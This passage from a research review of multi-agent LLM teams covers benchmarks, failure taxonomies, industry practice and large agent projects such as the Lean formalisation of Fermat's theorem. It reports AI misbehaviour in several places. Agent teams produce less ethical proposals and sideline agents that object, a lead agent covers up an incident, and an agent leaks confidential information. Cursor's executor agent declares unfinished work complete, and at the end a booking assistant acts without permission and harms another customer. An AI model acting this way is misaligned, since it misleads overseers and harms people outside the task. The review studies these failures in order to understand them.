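| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

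Open discussion did better than the orchestrator on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). The change averaged −0.3% over all the benchmarks and team types, but this average is a poor predictor of the change on any particular task.

The best and worst results depended on how easily the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. This raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a short sequence of dependent steps: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the recipe takes one search and every agent can already see the inventory. Messages between agents used up effort they needed for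 the task.

The gain on financial analysis may also come partly from the team doing more work. Kim and colleagues say they matched the computation, but their settings limit a single agent to 10 steps, while three workers under an orchestrator can each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, or 45 steps in all. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centrally managed teams took 27.7. The difference in budget is less likely to explain the large losses in Minecraft, because a team with more turns should have had the advantage. However, the independent teams' 70% loss is partly due to a weak design, since these teams did not vote.

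Kim and colleagues found that every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent at software repair. The individual comparisons are very uncertain, because the study used only 20 software problems and each score could be off by about 20 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models did worse together than one alone.

### The 45% threshold and the error figures

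Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the team still has to spend effort coordinating. The pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line work.

The figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from dividing two regression coefficients, and the confidence interval for one of them includes zero. It also has exceptions. Discussion improved office work even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the orchestrator hurt command-line work even though the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

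Kim and colleagues overstate the evidence for this saturation effect when they call it their most robust result. When they accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the term that tests whether adding agents helps less on tasks where a single agent scores higher was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's score by itself remained significant, but that only means that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. A related term, which combines the single agent's score with error amplification, also remained significant.

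Kim and colleagues measured error amplification by estimating from the agents' transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, independent agents scored 17.2 and teams with a central orchestrator scored 4.4. The 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The error amplification figures suggest that an orchestrator that checks results stops some errors from spreading, though 4.4 is still worse than a single agent. Error amplification also didn't predict performance by itself once the regression included the other measures.

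### Picking the best architecture without predicting its score

The same regression predicts success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). Yet it picked the best of the five architectures in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

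Both figures can be true because a formula only has to rank the architectures correctly to pick the best one. Suppose a single agent would score 35%, independent agents 55% and a team with an orchestrator 63%. A formula that predicts 50%, 52% and 54% is far off for the first and last but still picks the right architecture. Errors that shift all the predictions for a task up or down together lower R² without changing the choice.

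A builder therefore can't use the formula to judge whether the best architecture will be good enough to use. The formula also predicted scores poorly for a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it, so the 87% applies to new combinations of models and architectures on familiar kinds of task.

It did not reliably choose well for newer models either. Kim and colleagues tried it on the web research tasks with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it chose the hybrid team and predicted a success rate of 56%, but the hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%. The best team for each model used either an orchestrator or open discussion. These teams beat a single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each Gemini model, so some teams still helped newer models with this kind of work.

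### Better business results, worse conduct

All these comparisons score a team by whether it completed its task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, also measured whether the team behaved ethically. They built 12 tasks in which a better business result could come at other people's expense, and gave them to single agents and to teams that used the same model and had specified roles.

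In each of ten tasks, AI agents acting as a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The agents in the team played managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. Each task drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market share and profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. Language models graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

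The other two were programming tasks with a project manager and several coders. The first was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues scored these programs by running them, so the results didn't depend on a model's judgement.

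With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. The table shows the differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The business advantage is harder to interpret, because Shen and colleagues held the model constant but not the amount of computation.

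The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow assignments, and agents that only had to search the web or forecast revenue seldom considered who might be harmed. Second, when an agent did raise concerns, its colleagues ignored it and then stopped emailing it. Reviewers didn't solve the problem. In one run of the news task, a coder asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it without comment despite having written a more balanced one.

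These teams had the kind of specified roles that Pappu and colleagues recommend, but dividing the work into roles apparently contributed to the problem. A limit on the whole task can be lost when a manager writes the assignments, unless the manager repeats it in each one.

The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consultancy (−0.045) and sepsis (−0.007) tasks but stayed the same for the news recommender. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent ones. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a team and as a single agent, so its lack of a consistent gap isn't necessarily reassuring.

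A client who judged the Opus 4.1 proposals by their business case alone would have preferred the teams' work. The graders could detect the ethical problems in the finished proposals because they had instructions to look for them. But a finished proposal doesn't show that an agent objected and the others cut it out of the conversation, so a reviewer has to read the agents' messages to find out about such objections.

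## Records of how agent teams fail

To find out why teams fail, researchers also read execution traces, which are logs of every message and action in a run, and look for the points where the work went wrong. They usually start by noting what they see, then group similar notes into failure types and define each type. Several people then label the same traces separately to check whether they understand the definitions the same way.

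The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because two people labeling a rare failure will agree most of the time if both almost always answer "no". If they agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.75. A high κ means people apply a definition consistently, but they could still all be wrong about what caused the failure.

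### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 traces to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a set of labels for failures. Their human labellers agreed with one another (κ = 0.88). A language model, which agreed fairly well with the human labels (κ = 0.77), then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, a successor to AutoGen.

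| Group | Share of failures | Types, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
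| Verification and stopping | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These figures are shares of all labelled failures, and one trace can contain several failures. Agents rarely disobeyed their roles, so stricter role descriptions would directly address few of these failures.

In one trace in the design group, ChatDev had to write a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day. Its program chose from a short, fixed list. Cemri and colleagues then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, but ChatDev produced another fixed list and introduced new errors.

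In a trace from the misalignment group, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read the documentation and found that the username had to be a phone number. It used the email address anyway without telling the supervisor what it had found, and the login failed.

In one failure from the verification group, ChatDev's reviewer approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code would compile, without checking whether the game followed the rules of chess.

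### What better prompts and workflows changed

Cemri and colleagues also tried two repairs on each of two of the systems. In AG2, two agents solved school mathematics problems together. The researchers first gave them a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. In the second repair, they replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier. For the first ChatDev repair, they changed the roles so that only the senior agent in a pair could end a conversation, and they told the reviewer to look for unusual cases. In the second, work went back through review until the chief technology officer agent accepted it or the process reached a limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

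| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 84.3 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Better prompts | 89.8 | 89.0 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New workflow | 85.5 | 88.8 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

Every change raised the score, which supports Pappu and colleagues' advice to specify roles and workflows. But the largest gain, 15.6 points, was five more programs out of 32, and the improved team still failed on 19. The three specialised agents in AG2 improved results with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4 (p = 0.4). ChatDev's repeated reviews also used more computation, and no single agent was tested with the same amount.

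### The claim that 79% of failures are the design's fault

In the full MAST set of traces, specification and design problems, together with misalignment, account for 76.5% of failures. MAST is commonly read as showing that 79% of failures come from how people design teams and not from the models. That number comes from a smaller set of 210 traces, in which specification and design made up 41.8% of failures and misalignment 36.9%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites the shares from the smaller set.

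Adding the two groups together treats every failure in them as a design fault, but the most common type of misalignment, an agent acting against its own reasoning, could easily be a weakness of the model. The Wordle trace is ambiguous in the same way. Cemri and colleagues blame the system's design because a clearer request didn't help, but a model that follows instructions poorly would also have ignored the clearer request.

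A label records where a failure appeared, which may not be where someone could have prevented it. Suppose the travel team books a flight in the wrong month and the budget agent approves it. A labeller could reasonably call this a verification failure, but a stronger model might have read the date correctly, the budget agent might have caught the error if its role description had included checking dates, and a line of code could have rejected the booking. We can only learn which of these fixes would have worked, and how often, by testing them one at a time.

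The results in Ishfaq and Melo (2026), *ToMAS*, give reasons to doubt the common reading, although the paper repeats it. Ishfaq and Melo searched the traces labelled as misalignment for cases in which one agent had failed to account for what another knew or intended. They set aside 258 of the 423 traces in their first inventory because the partner was only a program that ran code. In a fuller pass over 242 traces from other systems, 39 clearly showed such a failure. Those 39 are not a count of all genuine misalignment, because Ishfaq and Melo also rejected traces with too little evidence to identify a better action.

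The share of clear cases also varied with the model. Ishfaq and Melo found 28 clear cases in 53 MetaGPT traces with GPT-4o, 4 in 47 with Claude and none in 86 with CodeLlama, so the same label covered quite different problems when the same design ran on different models.

Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models would not be enough to remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents this conjecture as a finding. The repairs show that design matters, but not what share of failures better design could prevent.

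Using a language model to assign causes to failures adds uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, and the models sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

### Why debates end on the wrong answer

MAST also lacks a clear label for the compromises that Pappu and colleagues observed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team that drifted towards a middle value while seeking consensus, but the paper matches this drift only loosely to one of MAST's types.

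In October 2026, Pitre, Hou and colleagues published a more detailed taxonomy of such failures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended on a wrong answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, and the debaters were open models, some small. A language model did most of the labelling. When people described failures in 200 of the debates without seeing the taxonomy, 93% of the errors they noted matched one of its detailed labels.

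Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the correct answer, and 91% of them contained at least one error. The table compares these debates with failed ones on the same kinds of question.

| Type of error | Correct debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a consensus | 51% | 93% |
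| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

They conclude that a team's success depends on whether it recovers from its mistakes rather than whether it makes any. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered. The labelling also favours their conclusion, because the instructions for the failed debates presupposed a failure, while those for the correct debates did not reveal the outcome.

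Another part of the study suggests that this matters. Pitre and colleagues compared one correct and one incorrect debate on each of 152 questions, hiding both outcomes from the labelling model. Premature consensus was about equally common in correct and incorrect debates, whereas in the earlier comparison it had been 3.5 times as common in failed debates. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, and harder questions may explain some of the rest.

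Counts of right and wrong answers don't depend on these labels. Teams kept the right answer about 90% of the time when the majority started with it, and reached it about a third of the time when the majority started out wrong. Agents that were right but in the minority failed more than twice as often as they succeeded in changing the outcome.

Pitre and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions:

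- Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on questions that link several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%.
- Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.
- A supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but not the overall failure rate.
- Explicit roles, such as sceptic, verifier and evidence reader, had no detectable effect.

The last result is direct evidence that roles don't help much in a debate, but it doesn't cover teams whose roles give members different tools or separate parts of a long job. Pitre and colleagues recommend that workflows check the evidence and keep considering dissenting answers before the team settles on one.

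### Newer models and private information

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to runs with three newer models. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and the gaps were similarly large with Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps, the most common failure in MAST, appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, so some repetition may just be part of exploring a problem.

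The other taxonomy from October 2026 also includes verification failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files, tools and instructions. Some agents shared a goal, such as preparing a legal memo, while others negotiated against each other. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The taxonomy has 20 failure types in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and behaving properly.

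Many of these agents never contacted their teammates, whereas Pitre and colleagues' debaters always saw one another's answers. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert report as "not provided". A teammate in its directory had the report, but the lead had contacted none of its three teammates. Agents were more likely to ask when the task named the documents that others held. A workflow that states who has what could therefore prevent some of these failures.

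Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents redid calculations. In one run, the only agent with web access found its browsing tool blocked and told the others that it couldn't search. The team believed this and scored zero, although a terminal command would have worked, as an agent in another run discovered.

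Noticing an error did not always lead to its correction. During a simulated security incident, an analyst pointed out that the lead agent had isolated the wrong machine, and named the right one. The lead, which had private instructions to cover up what had happened, refused to change its target. The analyst had no authority to act on the evidence. Checks worked when the software enforced them, for example by rejecting a result whose numbers differed too much from the expected ones.

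The score for the finished work often did not reflect these problems. In one contract dispute, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the service failure. The legal memo with the missing report still scored 0.75 out of 1.

Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated labelling, and their claims concern which failures occur rather than how often. Neither their study nor *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reran MAST's original tasks, so the results can't show whether newer models fail less. The results do show that agents still verify work poorly, fail to share information and fail to ask necessary questions.

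Failures in daily use can also go unnoticed for much longer than failures in tests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures that set off no alarm in a working agent system and that people discovered hours to months later.

### When every agent is right and the result is wrong

Some failures contain no wrong step to label. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) studies cases in which each agent acts correctly on what it can see, but their actions together break a rule. Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent both see that $500 is left, and each makes a sensible purchase for $300. Each purchase is within the limit the agent checked, but the total of $600 exceeds the $500 available.

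Heng tested this with a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times the allowed number of runs. When the agents could see the current total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st run, the team never exceeded the limit, and its average progress on the task didn't fall. Neither a verifier role nor showing everyone the total was a dependable substitute for a limit enforced by software, though five trials per condition is a small test.

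Heng also shows that checking each handover between two agents can miss an error. Three agents share the design of a beam that is 1 metre long:

1. The design agent records it as 1,000 millimetres.
2. The fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches.
3. The cost agent converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016.

Here one agent has made a small mistake, but each conversion looks plausible on its own. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares the last figure with the first. Checking each pair of connected agents is enough when the connections form a tree, as when every agent deals only with an orchestrator that holds the shared data. But if the connections form a loop, something has to check the whole loop.

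Heng also tested whether a team could solve a task when none of its agents had a necessary fact. In each of 40 tasks, three different histories led to the same log but required different answers. The model solved all 40 when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, extra reasoning, reviewer roles and voting produced between 12 and 17 correct answers, about what guessing would give. Adding one sentence that described the event brought the score back to 40.

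## Surveys of practice and developers' accounts of large teams

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Companies that use agents for real work have also had to decide how much of the workflow to specify in advance and when a person should step in. A survey gives some idea of what most of them do, and a few developers have described projects that gave agents far more freedom.

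### How companies build and check their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in use or being piloted, in fields such as banking, technology and corporate services. The study covers agents in general, not only teams of agents.

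Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a predefined workflow. One system, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. The agent works out how to complete each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software environment. The agent's changes had to pass automated checks before reaching the live system.

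Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems tended to allow more steps. The interviewed teams said they limited steps because of hard problems, plans that vary unpredictably from run to run, and delay, so a low limit is not always a safety measure.

Of the 31 respondents who said how they check their agents' output, 74% used people, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could name several methods). Both people and an LLM judge were used by 39%, or about three quarters of those who used a judge. In the interviews, every team with a judge also used human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and the software sends the doubtful ones to an expert, along with a random sample of the rest, because a judge can be confidently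 wrong.

The 74% includes people who assess output while a system is still in development, so it is not the share of systems that wait for a person's approval. Some of the interviewed teams require approval in use, such as one whose agent recommends repairs that only an engineer can carry out. Others rely on limiting the agent's access. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so a wrong conclusion could mislead an employee but couldn't change a database.

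### Whether common practice is a good guide

With only 31 answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, even if the respondents were typical. They may not be, since Pan and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and events about agents. The main results also leave out abandoned systems. Of the 20 working systems, 16 have fixed workflows, but this would be weak evidence about what makes a system work if most of the abandoned systems had them too.

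Pan and colleagues argue that teams deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control, and the interviews support this. But habit may also play a part. Many of the workflows copy the steps of an existing business process, and 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Without one, a team would have trouble finding out whether a looser design works as well.

Practice can also lag behind the technology. Ten of the interviewed teams named the models they used, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports results for newer models on hidden-profile tasks, where the shared facts are misleading. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the correct option of two about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. This is a large improvement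 on a weakness that earlier experiments found in nearly every model, though a single agent with all the facts still scored close to 100%. Some of the limits that teams set in 2025 may therefore be stricter than the best current models need.

Simon Willison, a programmer who published a conversation with members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, reports that an AI tool now contributes 65% of the team's changes to the product. People still review critical changes by hand, but the team increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review. The type of review depends on the stakes of each change, as IMDA's guidance recommends, and not on how many steps the agent has taken.

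### Teams that formalise mathematics

Some teams of agents have worked for days with very little human direction. Several of the best-documented cases are in formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check it. In these projects, agents wrote statements and proofs in a language called Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted.

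The table compares three such projects with the construction of a web browser by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

| Project | What people set in advance | Who directed the work | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run (dozens of agents) | A platform with a shared map of theorems | Agents picked their next theorem, and a researcher occasionally set priorities | Lean |
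| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run (1,000 agents) | One lead agent, 999 helpers and 60 statements to prove | The lead agent, then increasingly the helpers | Lean |
| Stacks Project | A loose hierarchy | Agents found tasks for themselves | Lean |
| Web browser (hundreds of agents at a time) | Planner and worker roles | Planner agents | Whether the code built and ran |

Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In several earlier attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

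The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's group at Columbia, describes the platform as centered on a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could see which theorems depended on which and choose one to prove next. Each theorem also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse one another's results. Peng's only mathematical input was an occasional instruction, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents had needed a reliable record of the work more than assigned roles. This fits Dochkina's experiments, in which agents that could read the others' finished work did best.

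Anthropic removed the platform for the second run. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished a new Lean proof in 28.7 hours. Anthropic made one agent the lead and told it to divide the work, but did not specify how the agents should coordinate.

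Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in a shared database for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It first gave each of the 60 statements to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for the lead.

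The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing it. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to the theorem, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks, splitting any that were too large, up to ten levels deep. They finished it 28.4 hours into the run, and Lean verified the whole proof 18 minutes later.

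The second proof is a seventh as long as the first, and the agents wrote a third as many tokens to produce it. The second team worked without a platform, but it also had far more agents, a newer model and 47 lemmas (supporting results) from the first run, so the comparison doesn't show that agents work better without one. The second run does show that a capable lead agent can design a working system of coordination for itself. The team was not fully self-organising, because people had set the lead and helper roles, the list of statements and the rule that a result counted only once Lean had accepted it.

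A team formalising an existing proof also starts with a plan. The agents' map of theorems in the first run closely followed Wiles's argument, so mathematicians had already worked out much of how to divide the work. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the theorem by hand, said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A team that has to find a new argument, or decide what the problem is, doesn't have such a plan to follow.

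The start-up Axiom Math used a looser arrangement to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes a member of the technical staff as saying that the company imposed a hierarchy but did not dictate what every agent did. The agents looked for tasks they could do in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught them what good formal mathematics looks like. Lean can reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether a definition will be convenient for the thousands of results that build on it.

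### Coding teams that changed their structure

Cursor tried several structures while its agents built a web browser. Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes what went wrong with each:

1. Agents with equal roles used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to choose their own tasks. They often locked the file for too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents got through only as much work as one to three. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.
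2. Cursor then introduced a planner, an executor that led the work, workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but everyone had to wait for the slowest worker, and a plan written at the start couldn't adapt to new problems.
3. Next, the executor did its own planning and the judge disappeared. With so many duties, the executor began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that unfinished work was complete.
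4. In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same in turn. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and sends a report to the planner that requested it.

The final system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 code changes per hour. Lin's account supports clear roles but also shows that a role can be too broad and a workflow too rigid. Cursor removed another role, an integrator that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

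Lin reports no measurements that compare the four designs on the same task, and Cursor changed models and instructions along the way. The first design may also have failed partly because of the shared file. In the second Fermat run, agents also chose many of their own tasks, but they coordinated through a database, which is built to handle many users at once. The models and the work differed from Cursor's, but the run suggests that equal roles may not have been Cursor's only problem.

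Instructions mattered as much as structure. When Cursor told the agents to implement the technical standards for browsers, they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. They also treated speed as unimportant until the instructions mentioned it. Such omissions did more harm with more agents, because hundreds of them followed the same incomplete instruction at once.

Anthropic compared team structures directly in *Patterns and problems*. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some teams were free to organise themselves, some received prescribed roles such as core programming or play testing, and others had to take assignments from a chief executive agent. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. A test is unlikely to detect a better structure when every result is poor, so this is weak evidence against roles.

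The choice of model had a clearer effect on how the agents worked together. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both merged few of them into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of their changes while also doing a substantial amount of shared work.

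Self-organisation did better when the work was easy to divide. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, whereas independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would find more than either alone. An arbiter agent decided which of the team's findings were valid, so the team's total depends partly on a model's judgement.

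Agents with the same model and instructions also tend to make the same choice. When 30 of them started on an early version of the game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch with the same name. A list of separate tasks can prevent this kind of duplication without assigning roles. In Anthropic's project to build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer, each agent picked a different failing test to fix. This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and got stuck because it was one large job rather than a list of separate failures.

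Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a later, more ambitious project in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and a network driver. Starting up is a real test, but it is little evidence of whether the system is secure or will lose files.

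### When software can replace a human check

The mathematical teams could work with so little human direction partly because Lean checked every result. A helper that misunderstood its task or was too confident couldn't add a false theorem to the proof. The lead also didn't have to know which helper was the expert, because Lean would accept a correct proof from any of them. This avoids the problem Pappu and colleagues found in discussions, where the expert has to persuade the others.

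Software has weaker checks, because a test can show that a program gives the right output for certain inputs but not for all of them. Cursor found that requiring perfectly working code before every change nearly halted the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small error. It let some errors through instead, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release. This approach is reasonable for an experimental browser that Cursor never meant anyone to use, but not for software that controls payments.

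Even with Lean, people must still check that the statement means what they intended. If someone typed the condition in Fermat's theorem as "n is greater than 2 and less than 1", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a useless statement. To guard against this kind of error, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main public library.

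How much people have to check depends on what the project produces. The final statement of Fermat's theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so a badly chosen definition in the 13 million lines can't make it false. People have to trust only that short statement and Lean itself. In the Stacks Project, the definitions are part of the product. If one of them doesn't match the mathematical idea it stands for, every theorem about it can pass Lean's check and still be about the wrong thing.

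Mathematicians still read some proofs that a computer can check. An unreleased Claude model improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and produced a formally verifiable proof, but Anthropic also had two of its own mathematicians validate the paper and asked two outside experts to examine it.

Most high-stakes decisions have no automatic check comparable to Lean's check of a proof. Software can confirm that a patient's policy covers a treatment, but not that the patient needs it. The insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learns about its agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving care. Anthropic limits its recommendation of occasional human oversight to well-defined work with clear criteria for success, such as rewriting an old scientific program, where the agents can compare the new program's results with the original's.

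The mathematical projects also had low stakes while they were running. When Lean rejected a proof, the agents lost some computing time and tried again, so even thousands of failures were acceptable. An agent that sends a payment or changes a prescription may not get a second attempt. A check can therefore replace a person's approval only if it runs before the action and covers everything that could make the action harmful. For example, a $500 spending limit can't stop the travel team from booking a trip to the wrong city for less than that amount.

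The checker may not explain these teams' success. Formalisation also divides into many small tasks and follows a known argument, and either feature could account for part of the result. A developer could test this by giving the same team tasks with checkable answers, letting it use the checker in only half the runs, and comparing how many errors remain.

Companies also choose which projects to publish, and Anthropic, Axiom and Cursor all have products to sell. Their accounts show that such teams can succeed, but not how often. They do report some failures. Anthropic described its early attempts at Fermat's theorem, and its *Building multi-agent systems* warns developers that they often use a team where a single agent would do better. Some had spent months building elaborate teams before finding that better prompts for one agent were a simpler solution. But a company is more likely to mention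 failed attempts once a later one has succeeded, and outsiders don't know how many large teams ran for a week and produced nothing worth announcing.

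## Incidents in which agents acted without permission

Failed attempts by the mathematical teams wasted only computing time, but other agents in 2026 affected people outside their projects. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government cybersecurity agency, reported that an AI assistant reserving gym classes for its user had booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

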